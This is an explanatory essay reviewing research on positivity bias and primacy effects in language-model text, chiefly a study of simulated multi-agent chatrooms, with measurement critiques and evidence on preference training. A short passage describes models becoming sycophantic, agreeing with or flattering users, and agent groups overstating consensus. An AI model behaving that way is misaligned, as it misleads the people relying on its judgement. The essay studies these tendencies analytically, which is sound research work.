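# Positivity bias and primacy effects in language-model text, and how they shape simulated conversations

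## What the two biases are and how a conversation is simulated

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Their writing differs from people's in some regular ways, two of which concern tone and order. *Positivity bias* is a tendency to produce text, ratings or choices more favourable than those of comparable people or of the source material. A *primacy effect* is the extra influence of what comes first in a list, conversation or prompt (the text a model receives before it writes). The extra influence of what comes last is a *recency effect*. These tendencies matter a good deal in *simulated conversations*, in which language models write the turns of some or all of the speakers. Social scientists run thousands of these to study how groups talk and decide, and software companies use them to test customer-service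 systems before customers do.

An invented example shows both biases. A researcher has a model play three residents of a town that may close its high street to cars on Saturdays. A teacher speaks first and likes the plan because there would be room for street musicians. The second speaker owns a hardware shop, and his instructions describe a man with thin profits and customers who drive in to collect bags of cement. He replies, "What a great idea, music would really bring the street to life! Deliveries may need some thought, but I'm sure we can work that out." The third is a nurse who works nights and sleeps above the shops by day. She loves the plan too and wonders whether the school bands could take part, but she doesn't mention her sleep. The shop owner and the nurse both have good reasons to object, but he raises deliveries only briefly and both are delighted. The musicians, whom the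 teacher mentioned in passing, have become the main subject.

That alone doesn't prove a bias, because some real shopkeepers are cheerful and some real nurses like brass bands. To show that the model is biased, the researcher has to compare its output with a *human baseline*, meaning conversations or answers from real people in the same position. If the model is summarising a text, the baseline is the text itself.

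### How the software builds a conversation

Each speaker played by a model is an *agent*, with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation so far. Often a single model plays every agent, and the software calls it for each turn with that agent's instructions. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatrooms full of such agents, uses a setup simple enough to serve as an example.

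Each agent first gets a *persona*, a description of the person it will play. Bian and colleagues had the model write some personas and took others from PersonaChat, a dataset of short profiles invented by crowd workers. One profile describes someone who works in a publishing building and still loves an ex-boyfriend. The group then gets a topic, such as whether national security requires government surveillance. Person 1 speaks first, and the others follow in a fixed order. At each turn, the software gives the agent a prompt containing its persona, the topic and the whole transcript so far, and requests two or three sentences. The agent may also stay silent, and the prompt includes an instruction to do so if it would only repeat what others have said. The software adds each reply to the end of the transcript but doesn't record silent turns. The conversation continues up to a preset limit,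 which was thirty utterances for groups of up to five.

Other designs change the parts. A *user simulator*, for instance, is a model that plays a customer so that a developer can test or train another AI system against it. But the growing transcript is common to nearly all of them, and it does most of the work. Turn number *t* is a sample from a probability distribution

p(turn *t* | persona, topic, turn 1, …, turn *t* − 1),

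and in the chatroom design nothing else carries over from one call to the next. If the hardware-shop owner has a private reservation and doesn't voice it, the reservation survives only as far as his persona implies it.

Early turns appear in far more prompts than late ones because each prompt includes all the earlier turns. In a thirty-turn conversation, the first turn appears in 29 later prompts, the fifteenth in 15, and the twenty-ninth in one. Even if a model gave equal weight to every line of its prompt, the opening remark would have more chances to influence the conversation than later remarks.

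Tone can build up in the same way. Suppose tone is scored from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) and, to use invented numbers, each agent keeps 0.8 of the previous turn's tone and adds 0.1 of its own. After a neutral opening, the first reply scores 0.1, the second 0.18, and the conversation climbs towards 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, five times the rise that a single reply would show. If each agent also takes on 0.05 of the tone of the opening turn, which remains at the top of the transcript, the conversation settles at 0.65 after an opening that scored 0.6 and at 0.35 after one that scored −0.6. Real agents may not behave this way. With a carry-over of 0.2 instead of 0.8, and no direct effect from the opening, the ceiling would be 0.125, and a persona with a strong grievance could make the whole conversation more negative. The size of the carry-over needs to be measured, which a test on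 single replies can't do.

### Two different things called primacy

"Primacy" can refer to two effects. The first is in how a model reads a prompt, where an item does better than it should because it is listed first. A researcher can test for this by shuffling the items. The second is in which topics last in a conversation, when subjects from the first few turns keep coming back and later ones die out. The first effect may not explain the second.

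A simulated conversation can dwell on its opening subject even if its agents have no primacy effect in reading. They could instead have a strong *recency* effect and respond almost entirely to the latest turn. If a teacher mentions musicians, a shop owner responds by talking about musicians, and a nurse, reading mainly the shop owner's turn, does the same. Evidence about shuffled lists therefore settles little about transcripts, and vice versa. In any conversation, including a human one, early subjects also have more turns left in which to recur, so they will look important on most counts. The relevant measure is how much more simulated conversations favor early subjects than human conversations do.

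To see whether a conversation is circling, researchers track keywords from turn to turn or compute *semantic similarity*, which is how close two texts are in meaning. The usual method starts from an *embedding*, a list of several hundred or more numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Treating the lists as vectors **a** and **b**, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

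cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The cosine similarity between the vectors for two turns is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high value shows that the turns are about similar topics. It is weak evidence that the speakers agree, since "closing the street is a good idea" and "closing the street is a bad idea" share a subject and nearly all their words.

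### Training, and the neighbouring biases

Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. This produces a *base model*, which continues any document in roughly the same style. Given the start of a furious letter to the council, for example, it tends to keep writing furiously. In *preference training*, which comes next, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and developers adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of response more probable. In a common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. If raters tend to prefer warm responses, this training makes the model's responses warmer. Most simulations use models that have gone through preference training, so a simulated character, such as a worried shopkeeper,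 may talk like a helpful assistant.

Preference training may also encourage *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with or flattering the user. Bian and colleagues treat sycophancy as a form of *social desirability bias*, the habit of giving the answer that looks good instead of the accurate one, and they count positivity bias as evidence of the same habit. They grant that a model has no motive to present itself well, so the similarity they see is in the output. This grouping is reasonable as a description of a general tendency, but the biases it combines can call for opposite replies. If a user writes that her novel is worthless, a sycophantic reply agrees, while a reply with positivity bias finds something to admire. A socially desirable answer can also be gloomy, as when someone claims to lie awake over a cause that he rarely thinks about.

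In the high-street conversation, it is impossible to tell whether the shop owner is siding with the teacher, looking on the bright side, or saying what a good citizen would say. If the conversation is rerun with the teacher opening against the closure, the predictions differ. Sycophancy would make the shop owner oppose it too, while positivity bias would make him look for an upside. The rerun also matters for primacy, because when the speaking order is fixed, agents who agree with earlier speakers give the first speaker an advantage even if they put no special weight on first position.

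### How positive people are

A *sentiment score* is a number that measures how positive or negative a text is. Some scores come from a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples. Others come from a word list. The largest effort to build such a list also produced the best-known evidence that human language leans positive.

In 1969, Boucher and Osgood proposed that people use positive words more often, more diversely and more easily than negative ones. They called this the Pollyanna hypothesis, after the always cheerful heroine of a 1913 novel. *Sentiment Analysis of Children and Youth Literature* quotes their claim that "humans tend to look on (and talk about) the bright side of life". Part of their evidence was that people add negative prefixes more readily to positive words (*unhappy*) than to negative ones (*non-violent*).

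Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, tested the hypothesis at scale. They assembled 24 collections of text in ten languages, from books and news to tweets, film subtitles and song lyrics, and took the 5,000 to 10,000 commonest words from each. Native speakers then rated how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (happiest), with fifty ratings per word and about five million in all. The median word was above neutral in every one of the 24 collections. Nor were the common words carrying the result, since average happiness fell by only about 0.1 for every 10,000 places down the frequency ranking. With these ratings the score of a text is a weighted average,

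h(text) = Σ f(w) h(w) / Σ f(w),

where f(w) is how often word *w* occurs and h(w) is its rating.

This finding is about words in isolation. Dodds and colleagues say it doesn't make every text positive, and their own scores for *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* end low. In *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, Aithal and Tan (2021) studied negative reviews of restaurants, hotels, films, products and scientific papers, and found that even these contained more positive words than negative ones. Much of the explanation is that people complain indirectly, by writing "not great" or "not convincing". On average, only 11.3% of the positive words came directly after a negation, but a trained classifier marked 65.2% of the sentences containing positive words as negative. One of the paper's peer reviewers suggested that raters may imagine the nicest sense of a word when they see it alone, in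 which case part of the Pollyanna effect would come from the way the words were rated.

People and models may complain in different words, which could distort sentiment comparisons between real and simulated conversations. VADER, the word-list tool that Bian and colleagues used, has rules for nearby negations, which help more with "not great" than with "fails to support". If human speakers complain indirectly and agents say "somewhat disappointing", a word-list score will overstate how happy the people are and understate the gap between them and the agents.

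The human baseline also varies with language, type of text, and time. In the ratings by Dodds and colleagues, Russian books scored lower than Russian tweets, while English and German books scored higher than tweets in the same language. Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Find Word Optimism Is Linked to National Misery* reported research that found the positivity of language varied over time along with national happiness. The claim "more positive than people" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people, what they were writing, and when.

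### Order effects in people

Psychologists use "primacy" for at least two findings about people, which follow different patterns. The older line of laboratory research concerns memory. *First direct evidence of two stages in free recall* (2016) describes Murdock's 1962 experiments, in which 103 undergraduates heard lists of 10 to 40 common words, one every second or every two seconds, and then had 90 seconds to recall them in any order. In such experiments, people remember the start and end of a list better than the middle, so recall plotted by position forms a U. In Murdock's data, the advantage covered about the first four words and the last eight, and it was larger at the end. A standard explanation of the early advantage is rehearsal, since people silently repeat the first words while the later ones arrive. An agent with the full transcript in its prompt doesn't need to rehearse, so a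 U-shaped curve from a model would resemble the human result but be little evidence of a shared cause.

The second finding concerns judgement and is closer to what happens in a conversation. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) had 34 people hear a person described as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, while another 24 heard the same words in reverse order. The first group mostly pictured an able person with some faults, while the second mostly pictured a problem case whose faults held back his abilities. Even the middle words "impulsive" and "critical" tended to sound like merits in the first list and defects in the second. Asch argued that the first words set a direction for the impression and that people interpret later words to fit it. He thought a word's position mattered less than how its content related to what followed.

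The effect had limits from the start. When a further 24 people heard both orders, 14 said their impression had changed and 10 said it had not, some of them because they had waited for the whole list before deciding. In a follow-up with one dubious trait, "evasive", at the end of a flattering list, the difference was less clear. Some listeners pushed the word into the background, and for others it overturned everything before it. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, ran five experiments with 2,882 people in all and found a small primacy effect. Sullivan also checked whether listeners were just assuming that a speaker puts the important things first, by telling some of them that a computer had shuffled the list, and found no evidence for that explanation. (Language models don't simply copy the human pattern here: Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, got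 results that varied with the model and with the form of the question.)

The primacy effect can vanish when people judge real behaviour instead of adjectives. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) reports a study in which 1,395 people watched videotapes of 200 others in ten different situations and judged them. The researchers expected early judgements to weigh most in the overall impression, but they found that judgements from the later situations tracked it more closely. A conversation of thirty turns is surely more like ten episodes of behaviour than like six adjectives, so an agent that clings to its first impression of another speaker may be departing from how people behave, even though it matches the result of the best-known experiment on the subject.

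## Eight models in simulated chatrooms

Bian and colleagues looked for positivity bias and primacy effects in the same conversations. They ran 4,400 group chats with eight models and compared the transcripts with two large collections of human chat. The simulated speakers sounded more positive than the people, used fewer words of disagreement and stayed closer to the opening topics. But the comparison is uneven in several ways, and the evidence is stronger for the result about tone than for the one about opening topics.

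The eight models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3 and the older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct; Meta's Llama 3.1, 3.3 and 4; and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner. DeepSeek-Reasoner and o3 are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. Each setting had 50 topics: ten that the model made up, ten that consisted of three random keywords ("Telephone, Google, Human") and thirty debate questions, such as the one about surveillance. With two sources of personas and five group sizes (2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 speakers), there were 8 × 50 × 2 × 5 = 4,000 conversations. The other 400 used the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in groups of 12, 16, 24 and 32.

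The limit on utterances rose with the size of the group, to 50 for eight speakers and 150 for thirty-two. Bian and colleagues collected 178,824 utterances, out of a possible 179,000 if every conversation had run to its limit. So almost no conversation stopped early, although agents could stay silent once a topic seemed finished. The limits also imply that the small Llama wrote about a third of the utterances, so averages over the whole collection are weighted towards its output.

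The paper's appendix prints in full a thirty-turn conversation in which five o3 agents discuss cloning extinct species. The agents attach conditions to proposals but never oppose one another. A teacher opens by saying that she would rather protect the species that are still alive. The other four agree, including a factory technician who would love to see a woolly mammoth. By turn 15 all five have backed a small pilot project to help Blanding's turtles, with a community advisory panel. At turn 17 one of them suggests a Saturday workday at the wetlands, and from turn 21 to the end they talk only about the arrangements: the canopy, the sign-in table, the fruit and the salsa playlist.

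### What the people were doing

The human conversations came from crowd workers, who are paid for small online jobs, and their task was quite different from the agents'. For PersonaChat, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (*Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, 2018) paired workers at random, gave each an invented persona and told them to chat naturally and get to know each other. Messages were limited to 15 words, and conversations averaged about 15 messages.

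Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2023) built the other collection, *Topical-Chat*. They gave each pair some reading, usually a newspaper article and facts about three people or things it mentioned, and asked for a coherent and engaging conversation of at least 20 turns. The conversations averaged 22 turns of about 20 words each.

The agents, by contrast, wrote two or three sentences at a time. Turn 9 of the cloning conversation, for example, has 43 words. Besides having models as speakers, the simulated chats differ from the human ones in turn length, conversation length, subject and often the number of speakers. Some of these differences make the biases look larger than they are, and others smaller.

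### How long a subject lasts

To measure how much early turns influenced later ones, Bian and colleagues calculated *keyword persistence*. They started with KeyBERT, a program that finds keywords by comparing each word's embedding with that of the whole text. A word's weight is the cosine similarity between the two. In an example from the program's documentation, a paragraph about supervised learning, "learning" has a weight of 0.46 and "mapping" 0.37.

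They ran the program on every utterance. For each keyword, they added up its weights over the whole conversation, divided the sum by the number of utterances, and credited the result to the turn in which the keyword first appeared. In symbols,

persistence(*k*) = (1 / *T*) Σ w(*k*, *t*),

where *T* is the number of utterances and w(*k*, *t*) is the weight of keyword *k* in turn *t*, or zero if it isn't a keyword there. Here is a five-turn version of the high-street conversation, with invented weights:

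| Keyword | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Sum | Sum ÷ 5 | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| musicians | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 0.32 | turn 1 |
| deliveries | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | turn 2 |
| sleep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 | turn 5 |

In this version the nurse does mention her sleep, but only in the last turn. The word has the highest weight in the table but gets the lowest score, because no turns remain in which anyone could take it up.

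Keywords from the early turns, especially the first, scored higher in the simulated chats than in the human chats. Bian and colleagues call this a "hollow spiral", in which a conversation keeps returning to the same themes without developing them. The two reasoning models covered more themes than the other models.

Early subjects also have more turns left in which to recur, which can raise their scores considerably on this measure. Suppose every keyword has a weight of 0.5 and a one-in-ten chance of recurring in each later turn, regardless of who introduced it or when. In a thirty-turn conversation, a keyword from the first turn then scores 0.065 on average and one from the last turn scores 0.017. The first turn looks almost four times as influential as the last only because 29 turns follow it. The evidence for a primacy effect is therefore the gap between the simulated chats and the human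 ones.

The length of the conversations affects that gap, in a direction that depends on the comparison. With the same invented numbers, a keyword from the first turn scores 0.08 in a fifteen-turn chat and 0.065 in a thirty-turn chat, so comparing first-turn scores directly would favour the shorter human conversations and hide part of any real primacy effect. The ratio of first-turn to last-turn scores is 2.4 in the short chat and 3.9 in the long one, so comparing how steeply the scores fall would exaggerate the effect. Longer turns also leave more room to mention an old subject again, which probably raises the simulated scores.

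A more serious problem is that the software repeated the topic in every prompt and instructed agents to stay silent if they had nothing relevant to say. When the topic is the cloning of extinct species, the first speaker is bound to use words like "species", and the persistence measure attributes those words to turn 1. The words recur in later turns, but agents would use them even if they ignored the first speaker, because the topic appears in all thirty prompts.

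The crowd workers had no such reminder. PersonaChat gave them no topic. In an early trial, Zhang and colleagues noticed that workers talked about themselves too much, so they told them to ask questions as well as answer them, and questions tend to change the subject. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues kept the reading on the workers' screens, but it covered three subjects, and they wanted conversations that moved between topics. All of this makes the reported result more likely, though Bian and colleagues list spontaneous changes of topic among the things their setup leaves out. It would help to run chats in which only the first speaker sees the topic, or at least to leave the topic's own words out of the count.

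The cloning conversation is also mixed evidence. The teacher's preference for protecting habitats lasts, and Bian and colleagues cite the transcript as an example of anchoring on an early ethical framing. But the agents stop discussing mammoths after turn 12, and they spend the last third of the conversation on the workday, a topic they came up with later themselves. The model was o3, one of those that strayed further from their themes, so the others may well have returned to theirs more.

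### Similar turns, or just longer ones

The other evidence for circling is semantic similarity. Bian and colleagues compared each utterance with the one before it and with the same speaker's previous utterance. On both measures, the simulated turns were more alike than the human ones. The topic in the prompt would also raise these numbers, since it keeps all the speakers on one subject, and the length of the turns might too.

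Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, showed how large the effect of length can be. They cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With embeddings from DeBERTa-v3, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, even though the writers and subjects stayed the same. The size of the effect varied considerably between embedding models. Similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, which was trained specifically to compare sentences, but hardly changed with another model, mpnet.

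Bian and colleagues used BERT-large, which, like DeBERTa, wasn't originally trained to compare sentences. Their similarity scores are therefore probably sensitive to length, and the agents' turns were roughly two or three times as long as the crowd workers'. This pushes the scores towards the reported result. It's hard to say how far, because the difference in length was much smaller than the range Liu and Shu tested, and the effect may differ in BERT-large.

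Liu and Shu also offer a simple way to test this. Liu had earlier reported that conservative comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022 and that liberal ones changed far less. The two researchers replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any connection with politics or date, and 81% of the difference remained. Researchers could do the same with the chatrooms by replacing each turn with one of equal length from an unrelated conversation. Any part of the gap between agents and people that remained would have nothing to do with what the speakers said to each other.

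### Tone

Bian and colleagues scored tone with VADER. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, designed the tool for short social media posts. Ten people rated each word or emoticon from −4 to 4, and the average is its *valence*: 0.9 for "okay", 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible". The program adds up the valences in a text, with adjustments for negations and punctuation. An exclamation mark, for instance, makes a positive total slightly larger. According to the program's code, published by Hutto, Klein and colleagues as *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, it then turns the total, *x*, into a *compound score* between −1 and 1:

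compound score = *x* / √(*x*² + 15).

The total grows as a text gets longer, and the formula doesn't correct for length. One word with a valence of 2 gives a score of 0.46, two give 0.72, and three give 0.84. Suppose a crowd worker and an agent both use one such word in every fifteen and are otherwise neutral. The worker's 15-word message scores 0.46 and the agent's 45-word turn scores 0.84, although both are equally positive per word. Length would also make a negative turn score more negative, but friendly chat mostly leans positive, so the difference in length tends to produce a gap in the reported direction. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* recommends the compound score as a single measure for a sentence. The tool also reports the proportions of a text that are positive, neutral and negative, which would be fairer when turns differ in length.

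On the compound score, the simulated utterances were more positive than the human ones (p < 0.0001). With samples of 178,824 and 319,816 utterances, even a small difference would produce a tiny p-value, so this result shows that a gap exists but not that it is large. Bian and colleagues also compared the models one by one, using only the simulated chats with two speakers. The human chats were all between pairs too, so the number of speakers can't explain a difference between the human and simulated chats in this comparison.

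Seven of the eight models were more positive than both collections of human chat. The exception was o3, which was more positive than PersonaChat but didn't differ detectably from TopicalChat (p = 0.971). This doesn't prove that the two averages are equal, but the o3 sample had about 3,000 utterances, so a large difference would probably have shown up. If o3's turns were generally as long as the ones in the cloning conversation, it may have been less positive per word than the crowd workers, because length should have raised its score. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, scored lower than the other six.

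Another tool, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), avoids the problem with length because it measures the share of words in each category. The agents used a smaller share of disagreement and negation words than the people did (p < 0.0001). They used more words about thinking, such as "know" and "because", and more about achievement, power and reward. People used more informal language and more words about other people. They also used more emotion words overall, which seems odd because VADER scored the agents as more positive.

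Two explanations are likely. LIWC's emotion category counts positive and negative words together, so people may have used more of both while the agents used mostly positive ones. Or the agents' longer turns may have contained more positive words in total despite a lower rate. Both could easily be true, and separate rates for positive and negative words would show how much each contributes.

The shortage of negations is weaker evidence of conflict avoidance than it looks, because people can use negations without disagreeing. In a sample conversation that Zhang and colleagues print, one worker asks whether the other has children and watches *Game of Thrones*. The replies are "I do not have children at the moment" and "No, I do not have much time for TV". People who are getting to know each other ask a lot of questions to which the answer is no, and this would widen the gap in negations between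 people and agents even if the agents were willing to argue.

Other features of the human chats have the opposite effect. Workers in both collections could earn bonuses for good conversations, and in TopicalChat the partners rated each other's messages, so the workers had reason to be pleasant. The man in that sample conversation has a persona that includes the line "My wife does not like me anymore", but he says he is good and later jokes about eating Cheetos. Three fifths of the simulated chats were about debate questions. One would expect strangers to sound less cheerful discussing government surveillance than discussing snacks, but the agents sounded more cheerful than the humans. Comparing the agents with people in real debates would probably have shown a larger gap.

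The personas may have made some difference too. When the models wrote their own, they produced too many professionals, managers and technicians and too few farm workers and people in elementary jobs such as cleaning, compared with the world's workforce in 2023, even though the prompt had asked for ordinary people who matched the real distribution. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cloning group, all five of whom live in the United States, where few people farm. But comfortable professionals have less to complain about, so the choice of personas could explain part of the good mood. The personas from PersonaChat, which Bian and colleagues used in half of the conversations, don't have this problem.

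Bian and colleagues accept that chats between crowd workers miss much of what happens in real conversations, but they argue that the gap is clear enough for the main findings to stand. That is a fair answer to confounds that are small or that work against the finding, as the small talk does. It doesn't resolve the problem with length, because tripling the length of a turn can move its score from 0.46 to 0.84, which could produce a clear gap. A positivity bias in most of these models still seems likely, given that they were cheerful on contentious subjects and used few words of disagreement, but its size is much less certain.

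### Larger groups

Bian and colleagues also ran the small Llama model in groups of 2 to 32 speakers. The tone became steadily more positive as groups grew beyond five speakers. Similarity between neighbouring turns fell as groups grew from two speakers to four, then began to rise. Similarity between an agent's turn and its own previous turn peaked at about eight speakers, then declined. The researchers suggest that a large group of agents drifts towards consensus like an artificial echo chamber, whereas a larger group of people often brings more varied views.

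However, the bigger groups also had longer conversations, which could raise their average tone regardless of the number of agents. In the earlier example with invented numbers, each agent keeps 0.8 of the previous turn's tone and adds 0.1. After a neutral opening, the average tone is 0.42 over 30 turns and 0.48 over 150, because the longer conversation spends a larger share of its turns near the ceiling. Comparing only the first 30 turns of each conversation would remove this effect, although in a group of 32 some agents wouldn't yet have spoken.

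Something similar may explain why agents in large groups sounded less like their own earlier turns. An agent's previous turn is two places back in the transcript in a pair, but up to 32 places back in a group of 32, by which time the subject may have changed. The data also included no human groups larger than two, so the contrast with real groups rests on general expectations about people. The increase in positivity may be real, but given this gap and the use of only one small model, it is more a lead for further work than a finding about large groups of agents.

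### Does reasoning make a group more human?

Bian and colleagues suggest that structured reasoning could reduce the biases, because the two reasoning models were less positive and less repetitive than the others. They generally describe their evidence as correlational. The reasoning models differ from the others in more than reasoning, so their training could explain the difference just as well.

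They also limit their claims to settings where people mainly respond to shared text, such as committee meetings, deliberation forums and online groups. Yet their agents spoke in a fixed order and had nothing to decide or win, and the study leaves open what would happen if a group had to reach a decision.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, studied groups that had a decision to make. They discussed the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle in which people see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to test a rule. Shao took 100 groups of people who had discussed the puzzle and replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's original answer. The same model, deepseek-v4-flash, played the agents both with reasoning on and with it off, which makes this a cleaner test of the effect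 of reasoning than a comparison between different models.

About a fifth of the people never posted, whereas the agents almost always did, so the fairest comparison is with the 45 human groups in which everyone took part. All members ended with the same answer in 51.1% of those groups, compared with 85.2% of agent groups without reasoning and 95.6% with it. On this measure, reasoning made the agent groups less like the human ones.

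When Shao hid the agents' messages from each other, the share of groups reaching full agreement fell from 87% to 31% without reasoning and from 100% to 91% with it. Most of the agreement without reasoning therefore depended on discussion, while the reasoning agents mostly reached the same answer on their own, as copies of one model might. On the familiar puzzle, that answer was usually right. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern". The reasoning groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

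This is consistent with the results for o3, since Bian and colleagues measured tone and topics and Shao measured final answers. A group can sound as restrained as people and still agree far more often. Shao also found that the agents converged too little on a subjective task, so the result doesn't carry over to every discussion.

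## Where the positive tone comes from

A model could pick up a positive tone from its initial training on human text or from preference training. The common words in human text lean positive in every collection that Dodds and colleagues studied. One way to separate the two sources is to compare a base model with its *post-trained* version, which has also learned from example answers and preferences.

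A base model that copied human text perfectly would be only as positive as the people who wrote it, so human text can produce a bias only if there is some mismatch. For example, people may write about events more cheerfully than they feel about them, or a model may carry the tone of published writing into a private chat.

### What raters reward

Bian and colleagues looked for evidence of the second explanation in two collections of rated responses, PRISM and UltraFeedback. For PRISM, crowd workers in many countries talked with language models in late 2023 and rated the responses from 0 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that some of these conversations were unguided and others were about the worker's values or a controversial topic. UltraFeedback's ratings run from 0 to 10. Bian and colleagues counted responses rated above the midpoint of each scale as preferred,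 which included 71% of those in PRISM and 76% of those in UltraFeedback.

In both collections, the preferred responses were more positive on average than the others and closer in meaning to their prompts (p < 0.001). Both gaps were larger in PRISM. Training on such ratings could therefore reward models for sounding upbeat and staying on topic, which the agents in the chatrooms also did.

Even a weak preference could have a large effect. In RLHF, a reward model gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score r(*x*, *y*). As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, the raters' choice between two responses depends on the difference between their scores. The usual formula is

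P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(*x*, A) − r(*x*, B))).

Suppose that two answers differ only in warmth and that raters choose the warmer one 55% of the time. The difference in reward is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. Training pushes the model towards higher rewards, with a penalty of strength *c* for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of the warmer answer by e^(0.2 / *c*). With *c* = 0.1, a model that used to give the warmer answer half the time would give it 88% of the time. Real training only approximates this, but a slight preference among raters can produce a much stronger bias in the model's answers.

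The formula also shows a weakness in the midpoint split. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out, but the split mixes responses to different prompts. If one worker asks for birthday ideas and another asks about a war, the first response will probably contain happier words. If it also gets a higher rating, positivity and preference will be correlated even though neither worker chose a cheerful answer over a gloomy one. PRISM's mixture of open chat and controversial topics makes this more likely, and may be why its gap was larger. Comparing responses to the same prompt would remove the problem, and the data would allow it.

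Answer quality is another confound. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from PRISM in which a worker asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The worker preferred GPT-4's answer, presumably because it was right, but it was also longer. Since length can raise both VADER scores and semantic similarity, good answers may score as more positive and more similar to their prompts just because they are longer.

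GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, as *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) points out, so only PRISM is direct evidence about human taste. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that PRISM raters favoured politer responses, but votes in public chatbot arenas, where users compare two models' answers, showed no such preference. Enthusiasm was relevant to only 16% of the PRISM comparisons, and friendliness to 41%.

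Bian and colleagues accept that their evidence about the mechanism is correlational. A stronger test would use *minimal pairs*, two versions of a text that differ in one feature. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* uses them to test whether reward models favour antithesis, a rhetorical contrast. Researchers could do the same for tone by having reward models score a plain and an upbeat version of the same answer. They would then have to train language models on ratings with and without the preference to find out how it affects them.

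### How it feels to win five pounds

If preference training were the whole explanation, base models would have no positivity bias. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested one base model and nine post-trained ones. They asked each model how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 by guessing a shape, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). Each amount had its own prompt, and each post-trained model went through the task 30 times. The researchers then fitted a power law to the ratings:

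v(*x*) = β_gain · *x*^ρ_gain for gains, and

v(*x*) = −β_loss · |*x*|^ρ_loss for losses.

Here the scale β is the strength of the feeling at £1, and the curvature ρ sets how quickly the feeling grows with the amount. Ten times the money feels ten times as good if ρ is 1, but only 1.6 times as good if ρ is 0.2. All nine post-trained models had a ρ between 0.01 and 0.37, so even small sums produced strong ratings.

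In eight of the nine models, the scale was larger for gains than for losses, by between 1.2 and 24.3 points. The difference was largest in Gemini 3 Flash, which gave gains of £6 or more the highest rating but rated losses of the same size only about halfway to the lowest. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which rated small losses more intensely than small gains but did the reverse above about £2. People in a similar experiment had rated gains and losses about equally, so the difference is a positivity bias.

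The bias depended heavily on what else was in the prompt. Marks and Vollberg gave two of the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, two further versions of the task. In one, the model could see its earlier ratings, and in the other it rated every amount in a single prompt. Their fitted values for Kimi K2.5 imply these ratings:

| What the prompt contained | £1 gain | £1 loss | £10 gain | £10 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
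| One amount | 18.4 | −15.3 | 29.2 | −22.6 |
| One amount and the earlier ratings | 11.0 | −12.5 | 39.9 | −42.4 |
| All the amounts | 4.6 | −5.9 | 42.0 | −43.7 |

When the models could see all the amounts, their ratings grew almost in proportion to the money, and losses counted slightly more than gains. GPT-5 nano still favoured gains at £1 when it could see its earlier ratings, but not when it rated everything together. In a second experiment on share prices, the bias disappeared for both models in both further versions.

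It also largely disappeared when the models chose between a gamble and a sure amount. Marks and Vollberg estimated that the models gave a loss between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much weight as an equal gain. The classic estimate for people is 2.25, so the models still gave losses less weight than people do. That may not be optimism, because five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher, which suggests that they were mostly comparing average payoffs.

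The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, also rated gains more intensely, with a scale of 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses. If it holds, this result shows that a model can have this bias without preference training, but not how common the bias is among base models or how much later training adds. The evidence is weak. The scale for gains was larger in only 62% of the 60 runs (about 37), and chance alone would produce a share at least that high about one time in twenty. Some of the other runs may have been ties, because the fitting method allowed the two scales to be equal. The provider withdrew the model before the main experiment, so its ratings come from an earlier version of the prompts, which didn't state the odds of winning.

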